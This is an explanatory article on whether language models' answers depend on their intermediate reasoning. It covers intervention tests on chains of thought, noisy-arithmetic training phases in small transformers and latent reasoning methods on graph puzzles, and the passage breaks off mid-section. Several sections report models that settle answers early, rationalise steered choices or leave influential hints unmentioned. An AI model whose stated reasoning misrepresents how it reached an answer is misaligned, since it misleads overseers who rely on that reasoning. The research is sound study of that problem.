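# Accuracy without responsiveness: when a model answers correctly without using its intermediate reasoning, and how training reveals it

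## Correct answers and whether the reasoning produced them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The lists that the layers produce are the model's hidden states. The model uses the last hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model can answer a question immediately or first produce intermediate reasoning, which is whatever it produces between the question and the answer.

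The intermediate reasoning is usually text, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the input for what follows, so the model can use several steps for a calculation that it could not finish in one pass. But the question also stays in the input, and nothing in the procedure forces the model to use the steps, so its answer can draw on the question, the steps or both.

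In latent reasoning, a model keeps its intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of writing it out. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In "language mode" the model picks a word and takes it as its next input, while in "latent mode" it skips the word and uses its own last hidden state. Hao and colleagues first trained the model on written steps and then, stage by stage, replaced the first step, the first two steps and so on with hidden states. By the end of training, there are no readable steps between the question and the answer.

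A model acquires this behaviour in training. The training program shows it examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, repeating this over thousands of updates. At intervals the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers can load any checkpoint and test it as a complete model, but they commonly report results for only one. Hao and colleagues, for instance, evaluated the checkpoint with the best accuracy in the last stage of training.

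### Four properties, one recipe

A user asks a model how many eggs a recipe needs for 10 people if it needs 6 eggs for 4 people. The model writes that 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 eggs per person and that 1.5 × 10 = 15, and it answers 15. We can ask at least four separate questions about this answer. Researchers often group several of them under "faithfulness", the general claim that stated reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer.

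Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The answer 15 is correct and earns full credit, whatever came before it.

Step dependence is how much the answer changes when someone changes the intermediate reasoning but not the question. Suppose a researcher overwrites the first step with "2 eggs per person" and lets the model continue. If it answers 20, it used the altered step. If it still answers 15, it either ignored the step or corrected the error without saying so. This kind of deliberate change is called an intervention. Reading the text cannot replace an intervention, because seeing that the second line follows from the first shows only that the text is coherent. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore separates the dependence shown by a model's behaviour from the dependence a reader infers from the meaning of the steps.

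For counterfactual responsiveness, the researcher edits the question instead. With 12 people the right answer is 18, and a model that solved the first version should now move to 18. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, define the measure as a conditional probability. If A is the correct answer to the original question and B the correct answer to the edited one, then

counterfactual responsiveness = P(model answers B to the edited question, given that it answered A to the original)

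which equals the share of pairs with both answers correct, divided by accuracy on the originals. A model that solves 90 of 100 originals, and also solves the edited version of 60 of those 90, scores 60/90, or about 67%. The condition removes questions that the model could not do in the first place. The edit must also change the reasoning that the question requires and, with it, the correct answer. A model that sticks to 15 after somebody renames the recipe has done nothing wrong.

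Disclosure concerns what the reasoning text mentions. Suppose a question ends with the remark that a chef thinks the answer is 15, and the model gives a different number when the researcher deletes the remark. The remark influenced the answer, but if the written reasoning contains only a division and a multiplication, it does not disclose that influence. The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on the counting rule, because a model may write that the chef says 15 and then do the calculation anyway. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares a keyword-based classifier with a language model that judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The gap between the classifiers ranged from 2.9 percentage points for one type of hint to 43.4 for hints that appeal to somebody's opinion.

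None of these properties guarantees another. A model that ignores its written steps and works out the answer directly from the question, giving 15 before the edit and 18 after it, has full counterfactual responsiveness but no step dependence. Another model may follow its written steps exactly but still write steps for 10 people after the edit, which is step dependence without counterfactual responsiveness.

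Experiments also show that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't disclose what influenced it, and that the reverse can happen. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, planted cues in multiple-choice questions and tracked the model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step. The cues were an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor and a data field containing an answer. In some distilled models, which learn from the written output of a stronger model, confidence in the cued answer rose during the reasoning although the text never acknowledged the cue. In models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, confidence was high and mostly stable from the start, even where the text did acknowledge the cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used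 causal mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate stage, and found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer through the written reasoning. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore poor evidence that its reasoning steps had no effect on the answer.

### Three ways around the steps

The simplest way for a model to answer correctly without using its reasoning steps is to calculate the answer directly from the question. The question is still in the input when the model answers, and if the problem is easy enough, the layers can solve it without help from the steps. The steps may be sound, but the answer doesn't depend on them, so falsifying them doesn't change it, although changing the question does.

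A model can also use a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips the reasoning the task's designers intended. If the options for the egg question are 3, 15 and 600, a model can choose correctly by size alone. It can also rely on a chef's remark when the chef is right. Such a model does badly when an edit changes the required reasoning but leaves the shortcut in place, so high accuracy with low counterfactual responsiveness is a reason to suspect a shortcut. Zaman and Srivastava's result complicates this, because a hint may bias the steps towards the hinted answer, and the steps may then produce it. The answer then depends on the written reasoning, but not on the reasoning the question required.

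Finally, the model may choose its answer first and then write reasoning to match. Most of the evidence for this comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to read information off a model's hidden states. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers then pushed the hidden states along the direction the probe had found, a technique known as steering, and this often flipped the answer. For most combinations of model and dataset, it did so far more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

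Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar when models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes decode the choice before the model had produced any reasoning tokens. Steering changed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its written reasoning.

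These results show that an early leaning affects the model's answer, but they do not show that the text that follows has no effect. Steering may flip the answer by changing the steps the model writes. Direct calculation is also compatible with narration, since a model that can solve a problem in its layers may well have done so before it writes the first step.

### Equal accuracy, unequal dependence

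The table below gives invented results for two models on 100 recipe questions.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the model's own steps | 90 | 90 |
| Answers that change after somebody falsifies a step | 81 | 0 |
| Correct answers with the steps deleted | 25 | 90 |

An accuracy score contains only the first row, so Model A and Model B would tie on any accuracy leaderboard even though only Model A needs its steps. Model B could even get every question right and still have a step dependence of zero. This is possible because an accuracy test records only what the model answers after the steps it wrote itself, while step dependence measures how its answer would change after different steps.

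Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) make the same point about training in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* Their small models learn chains of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96. One chain runs from 2 × 9 − 19 to 18 − 19 to 96. A model can learn to get the last number from the middle expression, which they call stepwise reasoning, or from the opening expression, which they call skip-step reasoning. If the middle expression is changed to 20 − 19, stepwise reasoning gives 1 and skip-step reasoning still gives 96. But if every chain in the training data is free of errors, both rules predict every final number correctly and reach zero loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The data alone cannot favour either rule, so experiments are needed to find out which one a model learns.

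Results on larger models are similar. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) gave twelve openly available reasoning models a flawed piece of reasoning that argued for an answer other than their own and recorded how they continued. After controlling for model and task, the correlation between accuracy and the paper's faithfulness score was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the score is stricter than step dependence because it also requires the reasoning and the answer to agree, or the model to explain why it changed position. Most failures came from that requirement rather than from a lack of influence. The result therefore supports a general separation between accuracy and faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence about step dependence specifically.

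### Cutting, falsifying and replacing the steps

The basic tests of step dependence come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned as a helpful assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences, and then altered them.

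In the first test, they cut off the chain of reasoning after different sentences, keeping anywhere from all of it to none, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the answer was probably determined before the reasoning began.

In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one example, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the whole population own four or more. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%. This was not among the options, and it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so the error affected its final answer.

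Lanham and colleagues used the filler test to check whether a chain of thought helps only because extra tokens, whatever their content, give the model more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for the question, and accuracy did not rise on any task. For that 2023 model, at least, extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. They also had a model reword the chains, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy barely changed.

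The effects of cutting the reasoning short and of planting mistakes in it varied greatly by task. Lanham and colleagues summarised each test in one number, the area above the curve that shows how often the model kept its original answer. Zero means the intervention never changed the answer, and higher values mean the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Dependence, chain cut short | Dependence, planted mistake |
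|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
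| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. On ARC Easy, the model was 96% correct with or without its steps, so it had almost no need of them. More surprisingly, reasoning added only about one point of accuracy on LogiQA, yet the answers there depended on it more than on any task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate, and the answers still depended on it more than they did on OpenBookQA or ARC. Steps can evidently change an answer without improving it, so the accuracy gained from reasoning is not a usable proxy for step dependence either.

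Lanham and colleagues suspected that the model relied on its chain of thought when it could not do the task without it. Their finding that larger models depended less on their chains of thought on most tasks fits this. They also acknowledged the main weakness of their tests, which is that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check them against.

The pattern also appears in much newer models. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, ran the cutting test on DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and on GPT-OSS 120B. They compared the models' answers with the judgments of a second language model, which read the same partial reasoning and decided whether it had reached an answer. On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the models could answer accurately from the start, long before the text indicated a conclusion. On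 GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early answers were near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The difference between the two benchmarks was sharp in DeepSeek-R1 and milder in GPT-OSS, which still showed some gap between its early answers and its visible reasoning on GPQA-Diamond.

Models of similar size also differ on the same questions, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared answers before and after the chain of thought, mainly on tasks such as commonsense reasoning where written steps bring little benefit. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. A model may consider alternatives and return to its first choice, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning went unused. Still,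 such a large difference between types of model suggests that training has a considerable influence on how often reasoning changes the answer.

### What a final checkpoint hides

All of these tests measure a finished model at a single point in training. If the result is low, the model may never have learned to use its intermediate reasoning, or it may have learned to and then stopped as training went on. The tests can't distinguish these cases from the final weights. Choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy, as is common, doesn't help, because accuracy may have kept rising while dependence on the reasoning fell.

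Jin and colleagues trained models on the same reasoning problem and found one history in COCONUT and the other in CODI, a latent reasoning method that uses a fixed number of hidden-state steps from the start of training. At the checkpoints that a researcher would normally select, COCONUT followed about 17% of the edits that changed the correct answer and CODI about 4%. COCONUT had followed most of the edits at an earlier stage and then stopped, whereas CODI had followed hardly any from its first checkpoint onwards. The selected checkpoints alone would suggest that the two models had much the same defect.

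How to repair a model with a low final responsiveness score depends on whether it lost responsiveness during training or never had it. If it was lost, the task is to preserve it, and researchers can check whether the training procedure changed when the loss occurred. They can also return to the last checkpoint saved before the loss and continue training under different conditions. If the model was never responsive, the method has to instil responsiveness in some other way.

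This is the reason to measure a training trajectory, the series of values a measurement takes across checkpoints. How often to sample it is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues tested their arithmetic models every 1,000 updates in runs of 62,500, often enough to catch a phase that ends well before training does. A trajectory shows when a change happened, but not why. In COCONUT, the loss came as the training schedule replaced another written step with a hidden state, but the model had also trained for longer by then, so Jin and colleagues had to retrain it on a delayed schedule to separate the two possible causes.

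## Small transformers trained on noisy arithmetic

Wang and colleagues designed their arithmetic task so that they could work out in advance what a model would answer if it used its written step, and what it would answer if it ignored it. Every training example is a chain made of a prompt, a single reasoning step and a solution:

a × b − c → d − c → e

The step replaces the product a × b with its value d and copies c. The solution then does the subtraction. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts.

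In the problem 23 × 49 − 10, the product is 1,127, which leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 97, so the intermediate step is 60 − 10 and the solution is 50. The model receives the chain 23 × 49 − 10 → 60 − 10 → 50 as 11 tokens, one for each number and symbol, followed by an end marker. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it, but its errors count only from the first arrow onwards because the numbers in the prompt are random.

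The models are transformers, the layered design behind today's large language models, in which the calculation at each token can draw on all earlier tokens. The standard model has three layers and roughly 600,000 weights. It trains in about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so the researchers could train many models under different conditions and test each one throughout training.

### Two routes to the last number

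At the second arrow, stepwise reasoning evaluates 60 − 10, while skip-step reasoning goes back to 23 × 49 − 10 and does both operations inside the layers. Both give 50, and they always agree in an error-free chain because the intermediate step is just the prompt with one operation carried out. Clean data therefore cannot favour either method.

Wang and colleagues then added errors to the training data to favour one rule over the other. After generating a correct chain, they replaced numbers in the prompt with random ones at a rate ε₁, the prompt noise. They independently replaced numbers in the reasoning step at a rate ε₂, the reasoning noise. They left the solution unchanged, so it is still the solution from the original, correct chain.

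Suppose noise turns the step into 31 − 10, so the chain reads 23 × 49 − 10 → 31 − 10 → 50. A model that relies on the step predicts 21, while one that relies on the prompt predicts the correct answer, 50. If the noise instead turns 49 into 5, the prompt becomes 23 × 5 − 10, which works out to 8, and only a model that relies on the step predicts 50. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, a perfect stepwise model is right about 90% of the time and a perfect skip-step model about 99%. Worked solutions would have this kind of noise if someone had checked the final answers but not the steps.

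### Two measurements at the solution token

To measure step dependence, Wang and colleagues used the interventional non-flip rate (INR), the share of chains in which the model keeps its answer after someone alters the step. For n test chains,

INR = (1/n) Σ 1{ argmaxₑ p(e | e₁, e₂′) = argmaxₑ p(e | e₁, ẽ₂) }

Here e₁ is the prompt, e₂′ is the step the model wrote and ẽ₂ is the altered step. The model gives each possible solution e the probability p(e | e₁, e₂′), argmax picks the most probable solution, and 1{…} is 1 if the two picks match and 0 if they differ. An INR of 1 means that no alteration changed the answer, so the model ignores the step. An INR near 0 means that almost every alteration changed it. High values therefore indicate skip-step reasoning. A companion measure, interventional distribution sensitivity, compares the full sets of probabilities before and after the alteration,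 and high values of this measure instead indicate strong dependence on the step.

The second measurement is prediction entropy, which expresses how uncertain the model is about the solution:

H = − Σᵥ p(v | e₁, e₂) ln p(v | e₁, e₂)

The sum runs over the possible tokens v. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one number, and about 4.57 (the natural logarithm of 97) when it spreads it evenly over all 97 numbers.

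Neither entropy nor the INR is enough alone. A stepwise model and a skip-step model can be equally certain, so low entropy does not show which kind a model is. The INR cannot distinguish a model that follows an altered step from one that becomes confused by it, because both stop giving the original answer.

### The noise threshold

Models trained without noise have an INR of 0, meaning they use the step. The researchers also trained models at four levels of prompt noise, from 0.01 to 0.5, combined with six levels of reasoning noise, from 0 to 0.7. For each level of prompt noise, they found a threshold of reasoning noise below which the models keep some stepwise reasoning. Above that threshold, the INR climbs steeply and altering the step hardly affects the answer.

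The threshold percentage of bad steps depends on how reliable the prompt is. In a blog post about the work, *emergent reasoning* (2026), Zhong adds that the models keep using the step even when it is slightly noisier than the prompt. This is a little surprising because skip-step reasoning would already be more accurate, so something other than accuracy must lead the models to use the step.

The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, where training by small weight adjustments tends to find simple rules before complicated ones when both fit the data about equally well. The rule that uses the step is simpler because evaluating d − c takes one operation, while a × b − c takes two. If this explanation is right, making the prompt harder relative to the step should protect stepwise reasoning.

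Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts of the form (a + b) × c − d, with the modulus reduced to 29. For example, (5 + 9) × 4 − 10 becomes 27 − 10 and then 17. The reasoning step now performs two operations and still leaves one for the solution. At a prompt noise of 0.01, models trained on these longer prompts tolerated more reasoning noise before switching to skip-step reasoning than models trained on the two-operation prompts.

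Another possible explanation was that the model relied on the simplified expression because it comes immediately before the solution. To test this, the researchers trained a model on noiseless chains in reverse order, with the simplified expression first and the full one in the middle. The model still relied on the simplified expression for its answer. Interventional distribution sensitivity was 24.7 in the normal order and 26.0 in the reversed one, which rules out position as the cause, at least on clean data.

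The paper is inconsistent about which kind of noise pushes a model towards skip-step reasoning. One sentence in the main text attributes it to higher prompt noise, but the experiment it refers to held prompt noise at 0.1 and varied only the reasoning noise. According to the appendix, higher reasoning noise favours skip-step reasoning, while higher prompt noise favours stepwise reasoning because going back to an unreliable prompt no longer gains much accuracy. The appendix must be right, because training would not reward a model for bypassing a reliable step to use an unreliable prompt.

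### Four phases in one training run

The threshold describes models at the end of training. Wang and colleagues also tracked a model over 62,500 updates to see how it developed during training. They used a prompt noise of 0.01 and a reasoning noise of 0.1, levels at which skip-step reasoning is the better rule by about nine percentage points.

At each test they compared the model's probabilities with those of three imaginary models: one that always evaluates the step, one that always evaluates the prompt, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all the numbers whenever prompt and step disagree. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They named each phase after the imaginary model closest to the real one.

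The model first learns the format. Within about 1,000 updates, it puts operators and arrows in the right places but cannot yet do the arithmetic. In the stepwise phase that follows, it evaluates the step and reaches about 90% accuracy, the most this rule allows when a tenth of the steps are corrupt.

In the mixed phase that follows, the model uses both expressions. If they lead to the same number, it predicts that number; otherwise it spreads its probability almost evenly over all possible outputs. Accuracy stays flat during this phase. In the last phase, the model evaluates the prompt and ignores the step, and accuracy rises to about 99%.

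| Phase | Prediction when prompt and step disagree | Accuracy | Loss of an ideal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | The value of the step | About 90% | About 0.8 |
| Mixed | Nearly even across all numbers | About 90% | About 0.5 |
| Skip-step | The value of the prompt | About 99% | About 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the noise levels, not measured. It gives the average loss at the solution token for a model that follows each rule perfectly and has the right confidence in it. For instance, a stepwise model should put 90% of its probability on the value of the step and divide the rest among the other values.

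These figures help explain why prediction entropy rises for a while even though training loss falls throughout. The added uncertainty comes from the chains in which prompt and step disagree, which are only about 11% of the data. On the other 89%, the prompt and step agree, which is good evidence that both are intact, so the model can be almost fully confident where it previously had to allow for a corrupt step. This lowers the loss by more than the uncertainty on the 11% raises it. Entropy falls again once the model learns to rely on the prompt. Most of the sharp drops in training loss coincide with a change of phase.

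During training, the model went from relying completely on the written step to not using it at all. The accuracy curve doesn't reveal this change. It shows only that accuracy rose to 90%, leveled off, and then rose again. The most accurate checkpoint comes from the phase in which the written step no longer affects the answer.

Step skipping is a different defect from the loss of responsiveness that Jin and colleagues found in a latent reasoning model. A skip-step model no longer depends on its intermediate steps, but it still answers an edited prompt correctly.

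Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the mixed phase in the model's hidden states. They compared the hidden states at the solution position when the prompt and step agree and when they conflict. The difference grew sharply in the mixed phase and shrank again as the model moved into skip-step reasoning. They interpret this as an internal consistency check and suggest that it may be an early form of the self-verification seen in large models. The measurements do show that the hidden states reflect the conflict. The link to large models that write "let me check that" in their reasoning is much more speculative, because the small model never writes anything about the conflict and cannot go back to correct its step.

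### When the last phase does not come

In two other noise settings, the model never reached skip-step reasoning. The table below shows why the result depends on the noise setting. When the prompt and the step disagree, at least one of them is corrupt, and the noise levels determine which is more likely to be intact. The percentages are again calculations that treat each expression as either fully intact or useless.

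| Prompt noise | Reasoning noise | Prompt intact, given a conflict | Step intact, given a conflict | Where the model ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% | 8% | Skip-step |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 47% | 47% | Mixed |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 8% | 91% | Stepwise |

When the prompt was noisier than the reasoning step, going back to the prompt would have reduced accuracy from about 99% to about 90%, and the model settled on stepwise reasoning. Longer training does not push the model to abandon a step that is the best available evidence.

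The setting with equal noise is harder to explain. In the main text, Wang and colleagues write that the model stays in the mixed phase because combining the two expressions gives the smallest loss. Combining them is better than using only one, but the model does it poorly. When the two conflict, the ideal prediction would put nearly half of the probability on the prompt's value and nearly half on the step's value, whereas the model spreads its probability over all 97 numbers. According to the appendix, this run did not reach the best possible predictions, and the researchers suspect that it got stuck at a point where small adjustments to the weights no longer help much. The model may therefore still improve with longer training, but 62,500 updates are too few to tell.

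They also mapped the phases across many levels of reasoning noise, with prompt noise fixed at 0.1. As reasoning noise increased, the models went through more of the phases, and at high levels additional training moved them from stepwise towards skip-step reasoning. The noise threshold therefore depends partly on training length, and a model just above it may still be using its intermediate step if training stops early.

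The map also changed with the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines details such as which examples the program generates. Models trained on three datasets with the same noise levels changed phase at different times and, in some cases, ended in different phases. The order of events is therefore better established than their timing.

### Shortcuts in the prompt

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the model an easier way to bypass the step. The chains have the form (a − b) × c → d × c → o, with addition replacing subtraction half of the time, and the modulus is 38. If c is 0, the solution is 0 whatever a and b are, so a model can answer without working out d. The researchers also treated c = 2 and c = 19 as shortcuts, reasoning that these make 0 a likely answer too. This is true for 19, since the solution is 0 whenever d is even, but not for 2, since only two of the 38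 possible values of d give 0.

Wang and colleagues then compared chains containing these values of c with the full test set and reported that the INR was consistently lower on the shortcut chains, "indicating a stronger reliance on skip-step reasoning". By their own definition, a lower INR indicates weaker reliance. Their other measurements suggest that "lower" should have been "higher". On the shortcut chains, the model's probabilities changed less when a step was altered, and the model more often gave the right answer after writing a wrong step.

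Even with that correction, the experiment is weak evidence that the model learned to use the shortcut. Suppose c is 0 and someone changes d from 18 to 25. A model that works through every step correctly multiplies 25 by 0 and still answers 0. A model that writes the wrong d and then uses it also gets the right answer. The shortcut chains would therefore look less dependent on the step under all of these measurements, even if the model had never learned to skip anything. Changing c in the step as well would be a fairer test.

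### How far the result extends

The same sequence of phases appeared with a modulus of 83 and when the researchers put brackets around the multiplication. A five-layer model also ended in skip-step reasoning, but far more quickly. Its INR fell sharply and returned to 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 updates, and there was no temporary rise in entropy. All four phases reappeared when the researchers made the task harder for the five-layer model by raising the modulus to 113.

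The deeper model moved to the two-operation rule sooner, presumably because that rule was easier for it. For simplicity bias, then, how simple a rule is seems to depend on the model as well as on the number of operations, and a large model might skip steps that a small one needs. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most tasks, which is consistent with this, although those models differed in many ways besides size.

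Even the largest of these transformers is tiny, and every chain has only one reasoning step. A real chain of thought can contain hundreds of steps, and even a model with ample capacity might not be able to compress them all into a single pass through its layers. Zhong suggests that clean reasoning data may turn a pattern-matching model into one that reasons causally, but he notes that he has not tested this outside the synthetic task.

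Experiments with other kinds of written steps show that the phases do not always come in the same order. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on error-free reasoning traces, for up to 200,000 updates. In one task, the models wrote down each person's height and then named the tallest person. Midway through training, they often gave the right answer after a wrong trace. Later the traces improved, and the gap between trace and answer accuracy closed. This appears to be the reverse of the noisy arithmetic results, where the models relied on the written step early in training and later stopped.

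The two studies measured different things, however. Pengmei and colleagues took the share of examples with a correct answer and subtracted the share with both a correct answer and a correct trace. The gap shows how often a correct answer came with an incorrect trace, but not whether the answer depended on the trace. For example, if the heights are 65, 72 and 68 inches and the model writes 60 for the shortest person, the trace is wrong. A model that follows it will still name the right person as the tallest. When the gap closes, the model has learned to write correct traces, but it could do that without using them. Their analysis of which hidden states affected the answer found no clear pattern in the models that wrote traces for the comparison and sorting tasks. The study is good evidence that the accuracy of traces changes during training, but it cannot show that step dependence rises.

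Other researchers have trained models on traces unrelated to the accompanying problem. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that these models performed largely as well as models trained on correct traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a limit to this on synthetic grade-school mathematics. Models trained with the trace of a different problem scored only 16–20% on problems with more operations than the training data contained, about what a model would get by favouring the answer 0.

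Skip-step reasoning would account for both results. A model whose traces are useless can only learn to get the answer from the question, which may work well until a problem needs more operations than the model can do without writing them down. But the results concern accuracy and the validity of traces, so confirming this explanation would require altering the steps at successive checkpoints to see whether the models stop responding to them.

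The arithmetic experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results instead of teaching it to reproduce given text. A good reward might undo what noisy examples taught. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested this on a model with about a billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers first trained the model further on example outputs, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with anywhere from none to all of the reasoning traces corrupted. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

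Fine-tuning on error-free traces gave 43.6% accuracy, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. With every example corrupted, average accuracy fell to 13.8%. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was around 60% at every level of corruption. One condition, in which the trace contains an error but the final answer is correct, closely resembles reasoning noise in the arithmetic task. Of the three kinds of corruption tested, this one reduced accuracy the least after fine-tuning, as one would expect if a model can learn the answer partly from the question.

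The content of the traces seems to have mattered little for final accuracy. A model first trained on just eight very short examples, containing sums such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% for one first trained on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning supplies the form of the reasoning and reinforcement learning its function. They did not test whether altering the steps changed the answers, so the models could have recovered accuracy by using their written reasoning or by getting better at answering without it.

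## Latent reasoning models on a graph problem

A latent reasoning model doesn't write out its steps, so Jin and colleagues could not insert a false one, as Wang and colleagues could with written reasoning. Instead, they edited the question and checked whether the answer changed to match. They repeated this test at every saved checkpoint, using logic puzzles whose correct answer a short program can find after any edit. They also overwrote the model's hidden states, which measures something different.

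### The puzzles

Hao and colleagues built the ProsQA (Proof with Search Question-Answering) puzzles to test COCONUT. Each puzzle lists facts about invented categories, and the model has to choose which of two categories somebody belongs to. One puzzle has 23 statements in scrambled order, followed by the question of whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Three of the statements show that he is a lempus: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus.

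The other statements make the chain harder to find. Every terpus is a fompus and every fompus is a yerpus, but that branch ends there. Scrompus is at the end of a chain that starts with Alex (Alex is a rempus, every rempus is a rorpus, every rorpus is a scrompus), and nothing connects Tom to that chain.

Each puzzle is a directed graph. The names and categories are its nodes, and each statement is a one-way link between two of them. The model must find which of the two candidates it can reach from Tom by following links. On average, a puzzle has 23 nodes and 36 links, and the shortest route to the answer is 3.8 links long.

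One reliable method is breadth-first search, which lists everything one link away from Tom, then everything two links away, and so on until it finds a candidate. Hao and colleagues argued that COCONUT does something similar, because a hidden state can hold several possible next categories at once, while a written step can contain only one. Their COCONUT model answered 97.0% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 77.5% for a model trained to write its steps and 76.7% for one trained to answer immediately.

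Their own comparisons cast doubt on this explanation. When they kept the training stages but replaced the hidden states with a fixed "pause" token, accuracy was 96.6%. When they put nothing in place of the removed steps, it was 95.5%. Most of the advantage on ProsQA therefore seems to come from removing the written steps gradually during training, whatever replaces them.

### Stages in COCONUT, a fixed loop in CODI

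Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on the 17,886 ProsQA training puzzles. Every five epochs (passes through all the puzzles), the COCONUT schedule replaces one more written step with a hidden state, up to six. For Tom's puzzle, training proceeds as follows.

| Epochs | Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0 | Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. |
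| 6–10 | 1 | One hidden state. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus. |
| 11–15 | 2 | Two hidden states. Every brimpus is a lempus. |
| 16–20 | 3 | Three hidden states |
| 21–50 | 4 to 6 | Four, then five, then six hidden states |

The training error counts only the text that remains. No target specifies what a hidden state should contain, so training shapes it only through its effect on the model's predictions of later text. From stage 3 onwards, the only text left in Tom's puzzle is the answer.

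CODI has no stages. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, designed it to avoid a weakness they saw in COCONUT, which is that a model may forget what it learned in one stage when it moves to the next. They train a single model on two tasks at once. As a "teacher", it learns to write the correct steps and then the answer. As a "student", it passes through six hidden states and then answers. A small additional network transforms each hidden state before the model takes it as its next input. The quantity that training reduces is

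L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

The first two terms measure errors in the teacher's text and the student's answer, and α, β and γ are fixed weights. The third term is the absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the token just before the answer, averaged over all layers. Training adjusts only the student to reduce this difference. The student thus learns to reach the same state as the teacher does after reading the correct steps, but it gets no target for its six intermediate states.

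CODI worked well on the GSM8K word problems, where Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 model scored 43.7% with hidden states and 44.1% with written steps. Jin and colleagues had to adapt the method for ProsQA, as Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) had done before them in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it without encoding the reasoning. Jin and colleagues kept the last step, which in ProsQA names the answer. Their CODI results may therefore reflect this adaptation more than the method in general.

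### One edited sentence

Changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" is enough to change the answer to Tom's puzzle. Tom is still a terpus and every terpus is still a brimpus, but the chain now ends at scrompus. The other 22 statements, the question and the two candidates stay the same.

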